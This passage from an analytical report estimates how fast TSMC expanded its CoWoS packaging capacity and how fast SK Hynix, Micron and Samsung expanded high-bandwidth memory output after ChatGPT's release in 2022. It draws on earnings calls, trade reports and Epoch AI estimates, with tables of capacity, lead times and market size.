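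Since wafers were plentiful, the number of finished chips depended largely on how many the existing CoWoS lines could package. CoWoS capacity is also measured in wafers, but these wafers carry interposers, which are much larger than logic dies. An H100's interposer holds an 814-square-millimetre logic die and six memory positions of about 121 square millimetres each, so it covers at least 1,540 square millimetres. By area alone, 45 would fit on a wafer. If the round edge wastes about the same proportion as it does with logic dies, about 30 fit.

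Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia boosts orders of compute GPUs for AI*, citing DIGITIMES, reported in 2023 that TSMC had promised NVIDIA an extra 10,000 CoWoS wafers over the year, or 1,000 to 2,000 a month. At 30 packages per wafer, that was enough for about 300,000 chips, or roughly 40 percent of the year's estimated increase. The article on the hardware forum gets 600,000 because it multiplies by 60, which is the number of logic dies on a wafer, not packages.

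The same article puts TSMC's CoWoS output before the increase at 8,000 to 9,000 wafers a month, and TechPowerUp reported that NVIDIA took 60 percent of capacity. That would give NVIDIA 4,800 to 5,400 wafers a month. The estimated 456,000 chips in the quarter to October would have needed about 5,100 wafers a month, so TSMC could have packaged them on its existing lines. The 135,000 chips in the quarter to January would have needed only 1,500 wafers a month, which suggests there was a lot of spare capacity.

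That last figure is probably too low. TrendForce, in a release carried by TechPowerUp, estimated that demand for CoWoS had risen by almost 50 percent since the start of 2023, which is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA, the largest customer, more than tripling its use. NVIDIA may have sold chips in 2023 that TSMC had packaged in 2022, or the estimates of price and capacity may be wrong. The calculation shows that fuller use of existing lines is enough to explain the rise up to October, but it doesn't rule out other causes. TSMC was already adding machines in the second half of the year, and neither it nor NVIDIA publishes separate output figures for the new and older machines.

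Better yields can't have added much output. Epoch AI puts the yield of the type of CoWoS used for Hopper chips at 95 to 99 percent, so even a rise from 95 to 99 would give only 4 percent more chips. Logic die yields had more room to improve, but raising them would mostly have added to a supply that was already ample.

NVIDIA could also have taken packaging slots from other companies. If it had 60 percent of capacity, taking all the rest would have raised its output by two-thirds, but in practice it could not have come close to that. TechPowerUp reported that AMD, Amazon and Broadcom were placing urgent orders of their own. Patel and Wong identify Broadcom's CoWoS orders as Google's AI chips, so most of the slots NVIDIA could have taken were already producing AI chips for other companies. Taking them would have raised NVIDIA's shipments but left the world's supply of AI computing power about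 the same. On these estimates, NVIDIA was using about all of its share of the original lines by the autumn of 2023, and any large increase after that required more machines.

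## Adding packaging lines

TSMC's original CoWoS lines were full, so it had to add machines. Analysts estimate that its packaging capacity reached double its mid-2023 level in early 2024, about ten months after a customer asked for more, and double its end-2023 level around August 2024, about 16 months after the request. Customers were still short of packaging in July 2026.

### From request to machine orders

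TSMC was already buying machines when it announced the expansion on 20 July 2023. TrendForce's *Advanced Packaging in High Demand, TSMC and OAST Increasing Equipment Orders* (2023) relays a report by MoneyDJ, a Taiwanese financial news site, that TSMC resumed orders for CoWoS machines in April, the month of the customer's phone call, and ordered more in June. In early October it placed another large round, which surprised an executive at one toolmaker who had thought the buying was over. Chen and Shen's *Backend fab toolmakers see short lead-time orders from TSMC*, published by DIGITIMES on 13 July, also reported that TSMC was ordering packaging machines at a faster pace.

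TSMC therefore committed itself in steps, and the three months between the request and the announcement were not all spent deliberating.

| Date | Step | Months after 20 April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| By 20 April 2023 | A customer requests much more CoWoS capacity | 0 |
| April 2023 | TSMC resumes machine orders | about 0 |
| June 2023 | Second round of orders; the Zhunan plant opens | about 2 |
| 20 July 2023 | TSMC announces that capacity will double | 3 |
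| Early October 2023 | Third round of orders; toolmakers have shipped some machines | 5 to 6 |
| By mid-2024 | Planned end of installation for machines added to the order in September 2023 | up to 14 |
| 18 July 2024 | TSMC reports that capacity has more than doubled in a year | 15 |

The rows on machine orders and installation rely on unnamed sources at suppliers. TSMC is the source for the request, the announcement and the July 2024 report.

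### The machines and their lead times

A CoWoS line needs many kinds of machine. *AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes the process in three stages. TSMC first makes the interposer, using much the same equipment as an ordinary chip factory. It etches deep holes into a blank wafer, fills them with copper and builds layers of wiring on top. In the second stage, machines called flip-chip bonders place the logic dies and HBM stacks on the interposer wafer, an oven melts the solder beneath them, and resin fills the gaps. TSMC then covers the dies in more resin and grinds the back of the interposer until the copper shows. In the last stage, it cuts the wafer into separate packages and attaches each one to a substrate.

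Trade reports from 2023 name the suppliers but do not compare the machines' delivery times, so it is uncertain which machine held up the others. The best-documented orders are for wet-process machines, which use liquid chemicals to clean wafers, strip coatings and etch away unwanted metal. According to TrendForce's October report, the Taiwanese firm Scientech received more than 30 orders for them, and Grand Process Technology and others shipped nearly 20. Two more Taiwanese toolmakers, GMM and C Sun, had over 40 orders from TSMC's plant at Longtan. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Preps More Advanced Tools For AMD’s MI300, Booming Sales Expected* also names two Japanese suppliers: Disco, which makes grinders and cutting machines, and Apic Yamada, which makes moulding machines.

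The same article gives the clearest figure for tool lead time, an estimate of less than six months by the investment bank China Renaissance Securities in the summer of 2023. Later reports suggest that the wait then grew.

| Order placed | Delivery | Implied wait |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Lead time quoted by China Renaissance | under 6 months |
| September 2023, TSMC | Delivered and installed by mid-2024 | up to 9 months, including installation |
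| Early October 2023, outside packaging firms | March to April 2024 | 5 to 7 months |
| March 2024, TSMC | October to December 2024 | 7 to 10 months |
| A new order in October 2024 | 2026, because 2025 was almost fully booked | 14 months or more |

The September figure comes from TrendForce's *TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Sees Surge with Rush Orders from NVIDIA, AMD, Amazon* (2023), which reports that TSMC had just raised its machine orders by another 30 percent. The March figure comes from TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Sensing Increased Orders Again, CoWoS Production Capacity Surges* (2024). By October 2024, TSMC had ordered machines for 2026, according to a TrendForce account that btarunr reposted in *TSMC CoWoS Capacity Doubles for Two Years, Still Insufficient*.

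The middle rows could overstate the true lead time, because a planned delivery date may reflect when the buyer would have room for a machine rather than how quickly the maker could build it. This explanation fits the last row less well. If toolmakers had filled nearly all their slots for 2025, a new customer would have had to wait whatever its own plans were. A lead time of six months describes a toolmaking industry that had just been through a slump, so it is not a safe assumption for a surge that begins when order books are full.

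### What TSMC weighed in July 2023

On TSMC's earnings call of 20 July 2023, Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan asked when supply would catch up with demand. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said he expected the tightness to ease during 2024, "probably towards the end of next year". Asked how much capacity TSMC was adding, Wei said roughly "2x", which could have meant adding twice the existing capacity and so tripling the total. TSMC later corrected the transcript to state that its CoWoS packaging capacity would double in 2024 compared with 2023.

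Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley asked how TSMC could tell whether the demand was real. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, replied that the company could not extrapolate the "short-term frenzy" about AI to the long term, and could not predict whether the sudden demand would continue or flatten out in 2024. In its forecasting model, TSMC assumed that AI processors would make up a certain share of all data-centre processors, and Liu said it had yet to fit the model to real data.

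New packaging machines would stand idle if the surge in demand proved brief, but if it lasted and TSMC had too few machines, the company would lose wafer sales as well as packaging sales, because a logic die can't be used until it is packaged. Wei told Laura Chen of Citigroup that overcapacity was "not today's concern".

The cost of being wrong was also modest by TSMC's standards. Wendell Huang now expected total spending on plant and equipment in 2023 to be near the bottom of the range he had given in April. Leading-edge wafer processes would get 70 to 80 percent of it and specialty ones 10 to 20 percent. Packaging shared the remainder with other items, so if the total was $32 billion, packaging could have received at most $6.4 billion. TSMC doubled its packaging capacity while trimming its overall budget, which it could hardly have done if the shortage had been in wafers.

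A doubling was ambitious by the standards of TSMC's own forecast, which had revenue from AI server processors growing by nearly 50 percent a year for five years. At that rate, a doubling would cover about 20 months of growth. But TSMC kept ordering more, and outsiders' forecasts of its capacity at the end of 2024 more than doubled in nine months:

| Forecast made | Expected capacity at the end of 2024, wafers per month |
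|---|---|
| June 2023 | 15,600 to 16,800 |
| Summer 2023 | 14,500 to 16,600 |
| August 2023 | 28,000 to 30,000 |
| October 2023 | over 30,000 |
| Late 2023 | 35,000 |
| March 2024 | over 40,000 |

The first row is TrendForce's forecast of 12,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, increased by the 30 to 40 percent growth it predicted for 2024. TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Surges at TSMC* (2023) gives the August figure, which is JPMorgan's, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Boosts CoWoS Production 20% to Meet Surging Demand* gives the late-2023 one. Much of the capacity that TSMC had by the end of 2024 was therefore a response to requests made after the phone call of April 2023. If TSMC had known in April how much it would need, it could have ordered all the machines at once and probably had them running sooner.

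### Room in existing buildings

TSMC could order machines so early because it had space for them. The nearly empty plant at Zhunan took most of the expansion, but TSMC also made room at its Longtan plant. Longtan had mainly done fan-out packaging, about 100,000 units a month, with a smaller CoWoS operation. TrendForce's *Facing CoWoS Shortage, TSMC’s Taichung Plant Joins Capacity Support* (2023) reports that TSMC moved some of the fan-out work to a science park in southern Taiwan, although Longtan still had too little space to become the main site.

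At Taichung, TSMC began with the last stage, attaching finished interposers to substrates, and planned to add the earlier stage of placing chips on the interposer in 2024. A site's total can therefore be misleading, because a plant that does only the last stage adds no CoWoS output unless another plant sends it enough interposers.

In August 2024, Chen and Shen reported in *TSMC to see CoWoS production capacity reach 60,000 wafers in 2025* that a display-panel factory TSMC had just acquired would help it reach that level. Converting an existing factory saves the time needed to construct a building, but TSMC still has to refit it and wait for machines. Later estimates put capacity above 60,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, but they don't separate out the converted factory's contribution. TSMC was also building new packaging plants.

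### Help from outside packagers

Other companies could do parts of the work. Amkor, an American packaging firm, began providing some capacity in the last quarter of 2023, according to TrendForce's March 2024 report, and Siliconware Precision, a subsidiary of Taiwan's ASE, was due to follow in the first quarter of 2024. The first outside capacity therefore arrived five to eight months after the April request, sooner than most of TSMC's own new capacity.

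Outside packaging firms generally can't make silicon interposers and have to buy them from a chipmaker such as Taiwan's UMC, according to Patel and colleagues. JPMorgan expected UMC to have capacity for 5,000 to 6,000 interposer wafers a month by the second half of 2024. It thought these firms might struggle with the H100 and end up packaging older products such as the A100 and A800.

Packaging firms also had reasons not to expand quickly. When an ordinary package fails, the packager loses one chip, but a failed AI package can destroy several logic dies and eight HBM stacks, worth hundreds or thousands of dollars. The packager also earns only a thin margin on work that requires expensive machines. Shilov (2023), in *TSMC*, attributes this explanation to industry analysts. TSMC could better bear the risk because it also earned money on the wafers.

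### How much capacity TSMC added

Analysts estimate TSMC's CoWoS capacity from conversations with suppliers and customers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* collects year-end figures from SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry website, as well as TrendForce and DIGITIMES:

| Year-end | Wafers per month | Midpoint | Midpoint compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (inferred) | 8,000 to 9,000 | 8,500 | – |
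| 2023 | 13,000 to 16,000 | 14,500 | 1.7 times |
| 2024 | 35,000 to 40,000 | 37,500 | 2.6 times |
| 2025 | 65,000 to 75,000 | 70,000 | 1.9 times |
| 2026 (forecast) | 90,000 to 110,000 | 100,000 | 1.4 times |

The ranges show how far published estimates differ. They are not confidence intervals, and analysts who talk to the same suppliers can all make the same errors.

The 2022 figure is the least reliable because it is the mid-2023 output reported by Shilov in *TSMC Adds Advanced Packaging Capacity to Meet Nvidia Demands*. Capacity had probably changed little since December 2022, because TSMC did not resume ordering machines until April. As a rough check, six months at 8,500 wafers a month, followed by a steady climb to 14,500 a month by the end of December, would total 120,000 wafers for 2023, compared with the 110,000 estimated in TrendForce's report on Taichung.

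TrendForce cites investors who expected capacity to grow by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2026, reaching 90,000 wafers a month. This doesn't fit the other estimates well, because it implies a capacity of almost 17,800 at the end of 2022, more than any of them give for the end of 2023. Starting from 8,500, capacity would have to grow by about 80 percent a year to reach 90,000 in 2026.

Percentage growth has slowed since 2024, but the monthly capacity added each year has not fallen much. Using the midpoints of the estimates, TSMC added 23,000 wafers a month in 2024 and 32,500 in 2025, and analysts expect it to add 30,000 more in 2026. Forecasters who had underestimated capacity in 2023 later overestimated it. The TrendForce account of October 2024 projected 80,000 wafers a month in 2025 and listed 140,000 to 150,000 as possible in 2026.

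### When capacity doubled

To find when capacity doubled, take the midpoints and assume that it grew in a straight line during 2024, as Epoch AI does. It started the year at 14,500 wafers a month and ended at 37,500, a gain of 23,000. Doubling required a gain of 14,500:

14,500 ÷ 23,000 = 0.63 of a year

This puts the doubling in mid-August 2024, 16 months after 20 April 2023. The answer moves with the estimates:

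| End of 2023 | End of 2024 | Capacity doubles | Months after 20 April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,500 (midpoint) | 37,500 (midpoint) | mid-August 2024 | 16.0 |
| 13,000 (low) | 35,000 (low) | early August 2024 | 15.5 |
| 16,000 (high) | 40,000 (high) | end of August 2024 | 16.4 |
| 13,000 (low) | 40,000 (high) | late June 2024 | 14.1 |
| 16,000 (high) | 35,000 (low) | early November 2024 | 18.5 |

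If the estimates are all too low or all too high, the errors nearly cancel out, and the date shifts by months only if one year's estimate is too low and the other's too high. The date also depends on the assumption that capacity grew in a straight line. With the same midpoints but steady percentage growth, capacity would have doubled in late September, after 17 months. JPMorgan expected the expansion to speed up in the second half of 2024, which also suggests a later date.

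If chips took eight weeks to go from packaging to sale, those that entered packaging in mid-August would have been sold in mid-October, almost 18 months after the request.

The calculation's baseline is a more serious weakness. TSMC had already added machines in response to the surge by the end of 2023, so the end-2023 level includes part of the response. Measured from the earlier level of 8,500, capacity doubled to 17,000 in early February 2024, assuming the same straight-line growth. That was less than ten months after the request, and the low and high estimates give a range of eight to eleven months. Ten months is therefore the better estimate of how long TSMC took to double the capacity it had when the request came, and 16 months is the better estimate for the larger expansion that followed.

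Neither TSMC nor its customers publish dates for installation and qualification, but the shorter figure also allows a guess at how long they took. If the six-month lead time held, machines that TSMC ordered in April 2023 would have arrived by about October, and those ordered in June by about December. That leaves two to four months for installation and trial runs before February. Some machines may have been running sooner, since TrendForce already estimated capacity at about 12,000 wafers a month in its September report.

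### Forecasts of relief

TSMC's forecasts of its capacity turned out to be too low, and its forecasts of when the shortage would end were too early. Patel and colleagues were the most optimistic: in late July 2023 they expected shortages to last until the middle of 2024. TSMC's own forecasts kept moving:

| Date | Speaker | Expected relief |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July 2023 | C. C. Wei | Towards the end of 2024 |
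| September 2023 | Mark Liu | In a year and a half, so about March 2025 |
| 18 July 2024 | C. C. Wei | Balance in 2025 or 2026 |
| 16 October 2025 | TSMC's management | A narrower gap in 2026 |
| 16 July 2026 | C. C. Wei | No date given |

In July 2024, Wei said TSMC had more than doubled its CoWoS capacity in a year, according to SiliconANGLE (2024), but he expected supply to stay tight through 2025. On the same call, he said he hoped the tightness "can be eased in 2026", according to Constellation Research's *TSMC's Q2*. In October 2025, capacity for both wafers and packaging was very tight, according to VectorShift's summary of TSMC's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025).

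The following summer, in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the shortage had grown and packaging was so tight "that now it limits my customers' growth." He expected demand to remain very strong until 2029 or 2030. He welcomed EMIB-T, a competing packaging technology from Intel, because it would let customers use more of TSMC's wafers. Testing machines had also become scarce, and TSMC was moving money to whichever machines were delaying production.

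In Epoch AI's data, by contrast, packaging was the main bottleneck only in late 2024 and early 2025. As TSMC expanded its CoWoS capacity, the share used by the four big designers fell from nearly 100 percent to between 80 and 85 percent. By this measure, Liu's forecast of relief in early 2025 was nearly right.

Both accounts can be true if packaging became less scarce relative to memory but still fell short of what customers wanted. A designer with too little HBM can't use more packaging, but one with enough memory may still be waiting for packaging capacity. Epoch AI's timing is also less exact than its quarterly charts suggest, because it assumes that capacity grew smoothly between year-ends. Epoch AI separately estimates that the four designers used over 90 percent of packaging capacity in 2025, which would leave less room for the bottleneck to have eased. The evidence supports the view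 that memory replaced packaging as the scarcest step during 2025, but not that the packaging shortage ended.

### Why the shortage outlasted the doubling

In September 2023 Liu said that TSMC was meeting about 80 percent of its customers' needs. Its capacity was about 12,000 wafers a month, which implies demand of about 15,000. By the end of the year TSMC had almost enough capacity to meet that demand, so the shortage would have ended around the start of 2024 if demand had stopped growing.

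TSMC added more packaging capacity than it had promised, but demand grew even faster. At the 50 percent annual growth that TSMC expected, demand would have risen from 15,000 wafers in September 2023 to about 25,000 by the end of 2024, well below TSMC's capacity of about 37,500 by then. That forecast was for revenue, so applying it to packaging wafers gives only a rough guide. For packaging still to be the main bottleneck at the end of 2024, demand must have reached at least two and a half times its September 2023 level.

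Liu blamed a sudden threefold rise in CoWoS demand, according to TrendForce. That is hard to reconcile with TSMC meeting 80 percent of demand, because output would then have grown to 2.4 times its earlier level, much more than the estimated growth in capacity by September 2023. Part of the threefold rise was probably orders for later delivery, or else the old lines had been running well below capacity.

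Customers' forecasts are an unreliable measure of demand. Wei said in July 2026 that every customer gives TSMC an ambitious forecast in good faith, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". Customers competing for the same sales can't all succeed, so TSMC plans for less than the sum of their requests and checks how quickly they are building data centres. This protects TSMC from idle machines, but it will have ordered too few whenever the forecasts prove accurate.

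A supplier could end a shortage at once by raising prices until some buyers gave up, but Wei rejected fourfold or fivefold increases, saying TSMC's customers could not survive them. As long as TSMC rations packaging instead, buyers will report a shortage however quickly TSMC adds capacity, so the date when the shortage ends is a poor measure of how fast packaging capacity can grow.

### Larger packages

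Wafers per month also became a worse guide to the number of chips. In late 2024 NVIDIA began to move from Hopper to its next product family, Blackwell. A Blackwell B200 has two logic dies, each about as large as the H100's, and eight HBM stacks. Together they cover about 2,600 square millimetres, compared with 1,540 for the H100's die and six memory positions. If about 30 H100 packages fit on a CoWoS wafer, about 18 B200 packages would fit with the same allowance for waste at the edge, so NVIDIA would need two-thirds more packaging wafers for the same number of chips.

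How much CoWoS capacity grew in 2024 depends on the unit. If TSMC had used all of it for H100s at the end of 2023 and for B200s at the end of 2024, capacity would have grown 2.6 times in wafers but only about 1.6 times in packages, from 435,000 to 675,000 a month. It would have grown about 3.5 times in H100-equivalents, because NVIDIA's specifications give the B200 about 2.3 times the H100's 16-bit performance. The real changeover to B200s was slower, and other designers used a large part of the capacity.

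The new packages also required a different process. The H100's interposer is a single piece of silicon, which becomes more likely to crack as it gets larger. For Blackwell, TSMC used CoWoS-L, which replaces most of that silicon with an organic wiring layer and embeds small silicon bridges where the connections must be densest. TrendForce, in a 2024 release carried by TechPowerUp, warned that validating and testing this more complex process would take a long time, and expected no significant volume until the last quarter of 2024 or the first of 2025. Epoch AI finds that packaging was tightest in those same months. The overlap doesn't prove that the changeover caused the bottleneck, but machines waiting for a new process to be validated count towards capacity without producing chips for sale.

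Packages will keep growing. TSMC plans CoWoS packages of about 12,000 square millimetres, 14 times the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure (858 square millimetres). A wafer could hold at most five of them.

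## Adding high-bandwidth memory

Larger packages also need more memory. The three HBM suppliers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, responded at different speeds after ChatGPT's release, depending mainly on the products and production lines they already had. SK Hynix was already producing HBM that NVIDIA had approved, and its shipments more than doubled within five months of the first reports of surging orders. Micron had a new product to test, and began shipping in volume about nine months after reporting the demand. Samsung had large production lines, but NVIDIA was still testing its newest HBM a year after Samsung had sent samples.

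### What a supplier must do to make more

HBM is a kind of DRAM, the working memory in phones, PCs and servers, so a supplier can start by switching some of its ordinary DRAM wafers to HBM, but this sacrifices a lot of ordinary memory. In Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2023), chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra said a die of HBM3E, the generation after HBM3, is roughly twice the size of a die with the same capacity in DDR5, the newest standard for ordinary DRAM. Six months later, in Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2024), he said HBM3E takes about three times as many wafers as DDR5 to produce the same number of bits. If die size explains a factor of two, the rest presumably comes from dies and stacks that fail. A supplier that moves 10 percent of its wafers from DDR5 to HBM3E therefore gives up 10 percent of its bits and gets back only a third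 of them.

The supplier also needs machines to make the vertical connections, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), and other machines to stack and join the chips. The TSVs run through thousands of tiny holes in each memory chip, according to Asia Economy's *SK Hynix Focuses on Advanced Process Transition*. SK Hynix told analysts in April 2023 that the most important quality issue was preventing the excess heat that stacking can cause, according to Thomson StreetEvents' *SK Hynix Inc Q1 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023).

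Better yields can add more output in high-bandwidth memory than in CoWoS packaging, because one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. In a hypothetical case where each layer has a 97 percent chance of being good, 78 percent of eight-layer stacks work. Raising that chance to 99 percent makes 92 percent of stacks work, so the same machines produce 18 percent more. For twelve-layer stacks, which SK Hynix began to mass-produce in September 2024, the same improvement increases output by 28 percent.

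Finally, the chip designer has to qualify the memory by testing whether it works reliably in its own product. NVIDIA's tests take about two quarters, according to a TrendForce estimate in TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Micron*. A memory maker can validate ordinary DRAM on its own and sell it to many buyers, but SK Hynix said in Thomson StreetEvents' *SK Hynix Inc Q2 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023) that it plans and validates HBM with its customers, and that the firms agree on capacity in advance. It put the life of an HBM generation at about two years, and three months later said generations were about one year apart. A supplier whose product spends an extra year in testing can therefore miss most of a generation's sales.

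### Expansion during a slump

Demand for HBM rose while the rest of the memory business was losing money. In October 2022 SK Hynix announced that it would cut its investment in 2023 by more than half from the 19 trillion won (about $15 billion) it was spending in 2022. It confirmed this plan on 1 February 2023, according to KED Global's *SK Hynix to halve investment after posting first quarterly loss in decade*.

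Two weeks later SK Hynix's vice chairman, Park Jung-ho, told reporters that ChatGPT would create huge demand for chips, and hinted that the company might change its spending plan. Jeong (2023), in *SK Hynix may not slash chipmaking investment in 2023*, reported that SK Hynix and Samsung were already receiving a surge of HBM orders. That was on 15 February, 77 days after ChatGPT's release and about two months before TSMC's chief executive disclosed the request for more packaging. Jeong gives no figures for the surge, and NVIDIA was bringing out the H100 anyway, so some of these orders may have had nothing to do with ChatGPT.

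SK Hynix kept its overall spending cut but protected spending on HBM. In April, SK Hynix (2023) reported an operating loss of 3.4 trillion won on revenue of 5.1 trillion, and said it would maintain its investment in memory for AI. It told analysts it was preparing enough capacity for HBM to grow by more than 50 percent a year.

Micron made a similar choice. Its *Fiscal Q3 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2023) reported very strong demand for HBM because of generative AI. The company was cutting its capital spending for the year by more than 40 percent, to $7 billion, and starting almost 30 percent fewer wafers than at its 2022 peak. But it was putting more money into HBM assembly and testing in Taiwan. By September it expected spending on assembly and testing to double in the next fiscal year, mainly for HBM3E, and spending on wafer machines to fall again.

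The slump helped HBM production in one way, by leaving memory makers with idle wafer lines, as it had at TSMC. Micron's spare capacity soon disappeared. The company moved idle machines to its newest processes, which have more steps, so the same machines could finish fewer wafers. By March 2024, nine months after it announced the deeper cuts, its main lines were full again. It expected to end that fiscal year with wafer capacity more than a tenth below its 2022 peak.

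### When the memory reached customers

The table gives each event's date and, in brackets, the months since the first dated sign of higher demand at that firm. These are the dates of public statements and reports, so a firm may have known or acted earlier.

| Event | SK Hynix | Micron | Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dated sign of higher HBM demand | 15 February 2023 | 28 June 2023 | 15 February 2023 |
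| Plan to expand HBM | 26 April 2023 (2) | 28 June 2023 (0) | 31 October 2023 (8) |
| HBM3E samples sent to NVIDIA | mid-August 2023 (6) | end of July 2023 (1) | early October 2023 (8) |
| Output for 2024 sold out or agreed with customers | 26 October 2023 (8) | 20 March 2024 (9) | 31 October 2023 (8) |
| HBM3E shipping in volume | late March 2024 (13) | by 20 March 2024 (9) | NVIDIA still testing it in late October 2024 (20) |

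SK Hynix could respond fastest because it was already making HBM3 before the surge and only had to make more of it. Park (2022), in *SK Hynix to supply industry's best-performing DRAM to Nvidia*, reported that NVIDIA had finished evaluating the company's HBM3 by June 2022 and that mass production had begun. In July 2023, SK Hynix reported that shipments of HBM and DDR5 had more than doubled in the second quarter. Its HBM3 sales in 2023 were more than five times those of 2022, according to SK Hynix (2024), but that comparison exaggerates the response because HBM3 was on sale for only part of 2022 and some of the growth replaced sales of older HBM.

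New machines took longer to have an effect. In July 2023 SK Hynix said it would prioritize HBM in its 2024 investment, according to Asia Economy's *[Concall] SK Hynix's H2 Performance Depends on HBM and DDR5 (Comprehensive)*. In January 2024, 11 months after the first reports of surging orders, it announced it would double its TSV capacity, according to Daum's *SK hynix to double HBM investment as AI chip demand grows*. Its HBM sales in the third quarter of 2024 were 4.3 times those of a year earlier, The Korea Times (2024) reported. Even then it could not meet all the extra demand. Asia Economy's *[Concall] SK Hynix "Reducing Legacy Processes and Focusing on HBM3E* reported in October 2024 that the company planned to convert lines that made HBM3 and DDR4, an older standard, to HBM3E.

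Micron started from a much weaker position, with about 10 percent of the HBM market in 2022 by TrendForce's estimate. When it reported the demand in June 2023, it was already sending out samples and planned to begin mass production in early 2024. It kept to that schedule, but its first volumes were small. Micron's *Fiscal Q3 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2024) put HBM3E revenue for the quarter ending in May 2024 at just over $100 million, about 3 percent of the world market. Micron's HBM revenue first passed $1 billion in the quarter ending in February 2025, about 20 months after the company reported the demand and 11 months after it began shipping in volume.

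SK Hynix and Micron began shipping HBM3E in volume within weeks of each other, although they had been at very different stages a year before. This was probably because both were following the schedule for NVIDIA's next chip, the H200, which uses HBM3E. In April 2023, SK Hynix was already aiming for the first half of 2024. The 13 months in SK Hynix's column are therefore a poor measure of how long it takes to add HBM capacity, because they include time spent developing and testing a new generation.

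### Samsung's wait for approval

Samsung was the second-largest HBM supplier, with about 40 percent of the market in 2022 by TrendForce's estimate. On 31 October 2023 it told analysts that its HBM supply capacity in 2024 would be two and a half times that of 2023, according to Asia Economy's *[Concall] Samsung Semiconductor to Increase HBM Supply Next Year*. It had already agreed this supply with customers. Earlier that month it had sent NVIDIA samples of HBM3E, for which TrendForce expected the main suppliers to have definite results by the first quarter of 2024.

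A year later, NVIDIA was still testing Samsung's eight-layer and twelve-layer versions, according to Daum's *SK hynix posts record Q3 profit as AI demand fuels surge*. SK Hynix had gone from samples to shipments in just over seven months, and Micron in less than eight. Samsung's delay was already more than 12 months, and extra machines could not have shortened it.

Samsung was still making large amounts of older HBM. SemiAnalysis estimated that it exported about 7 million stacks to Chinese companies in December 2024 alone, just before American export controls took effect. That would be enough for 1.4 million AI chips with five stacks each. Epoch AI, which cites the estimate, assumes the stacks were mostly HBM2E, two generations behind HBM3E. Some probably came from inventory, so the estimate doesn't measure how much Samsung could make in a month. But because some of the world's HBM machines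 were making older memory, a count of all of them would have overestimated the supply available for NVIDIA's newest chips.

### How long a new buyer would have waited

HBM suppliers sell much of their output a year or more ahead. On 26 October 2023 SK Hynix told analysts that it had sold all of its HBM3 and HBM3E capacity for 2024 and was still receiving requests for more, according to Alacra Store's *Q3 2023 SK Hynix Inc Earnings Call* (2023). A new buyer would then have had to wait about 14 months for unreserved output. By 2 May 2024 the wait had grown to about 20 months, because SK Hynix had almost sold out for 2025 as well, according to KED Global's *SK Hynix’s HBM chip orders fully booked; 12-layer HBM3E in Q3*. Micron had sold out for 2024 and 2025 by late June.

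The wait for high-bandwidth memory grew even though output was rising quickly. The wait measures how far ahead existing customers had booked, so it does not belong in an estimate of how long factories take to expand. But it matters a great deal to a company or country that enters the market without contracts.

### Growth of the HBM market

Suppliers don't consistently publish their HBM revenue, so Epoch AI estimates the size of the market each quarter from partial disclosures:

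global HBM market = one supplier's HBM revenue ÷ its share of the market

If a supplier with half the market sells $2.5 billion of HBM, the whole market is $5 billion. If its true share is 55 percent, the market is only about $4.5 billion. Epoch AI takes the shares from Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, and checks the results against annual totals from Micron. It trusts its annual figures more than any single quarter. The estimates, in billions of dollars, are:

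| Year | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 7.5 | 18.4 |
| 2025 | 6.5 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 11.2 | 35.1 |

The HBM market grew about 4.5-fold in seven quarters, doubling every ten months on average. It shrank in early 2025, probably because of the earlier rush to supply China before the export controls. HBM that did not go to NVIDIA, AMD, Google or Amazon fell from about $2.65 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $0.94 billion in the first quarter of 2025, while the amount those four companies used rose from roughly $4.9 billion to $5.6 billion.

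TrendForce's figures also cover 2023. KED Global's *SK Hynix mass-produces HBM3E chip to supply Nvidia* reports TrendForce's forecast that DRAM revenue would grow 62.3 percent in 2024, to $84.2 billion, and that HBM's share of it would rise from 8.4 to 20.1 percent. This implies HBM sales of about $4.4 billion in 2023, or $1.1 billion a quarter, and $16.9 billion in 2024, close to Epoch AI's total for that year.

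Growth in 2023 is harder to measure. HBM's share of DRAM revenue rose from 2.6 to 8.4 percent, partly because ordinary memory sales collapsed. Micron's DRAM revenue fell 51 percent in its 2023 fiscal year, and SK Hynix's total revenue fell 27 percent in the calendar year. If the industry's DRAM revenue fell by between 27 and 51 percent, HBM sales rose to between 1.6 and 2.4 times their 2022 level. They then grew about fourfold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025, so the largest proportional increase came in the second year after ChatGPT's release.

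In July 2023 TrendForce expected the HBM market to grow by an average of 45 percent a year until 2025. Growth at that rate from the 2023 level would have produced a market of about $9 billion in 2025, a quarter of the actual size. SK Hynix was preparing for growth of more than 50 percent a year, which was not much higher, so part of the shortage came from plans that were too small rather than from the time needed to carry them out.

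### From revenue to gigabytes and chips

Revenue grows faster than physical output when prices rise. SK Hynix told analysts in October 2023 that each new generation of HBM sells for a higher average price, and that it did not expect HBM3E to push down the price of HBM3. HBM3E overtook HBM3 in SK Hynix's shipments during the third quarter of 2024, so customers were buying a more expensive mix. No public series gives the number of gigabytes sold each quarter. If, for example, the average price per gigabyte rose 25% between early 2024 and late 2025, the 4.5-fold increase in revenue would mean only 3.6 times as many gigabytes.

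TrendForce's forecast for 2024 suggests a smaller effect in that year. It expected supply to grow to 3.6 times the 2023 level, while its revenue figures imply a rise to 3.9 times. The gap was larger at SK Hynix, whose HBM revenue more than quadrupled in a year while it planned to double its TSV capacity. Prices can explain some of that gap. Better yields, machines added in 2023 and fuller use of its production lines could explain the rest.

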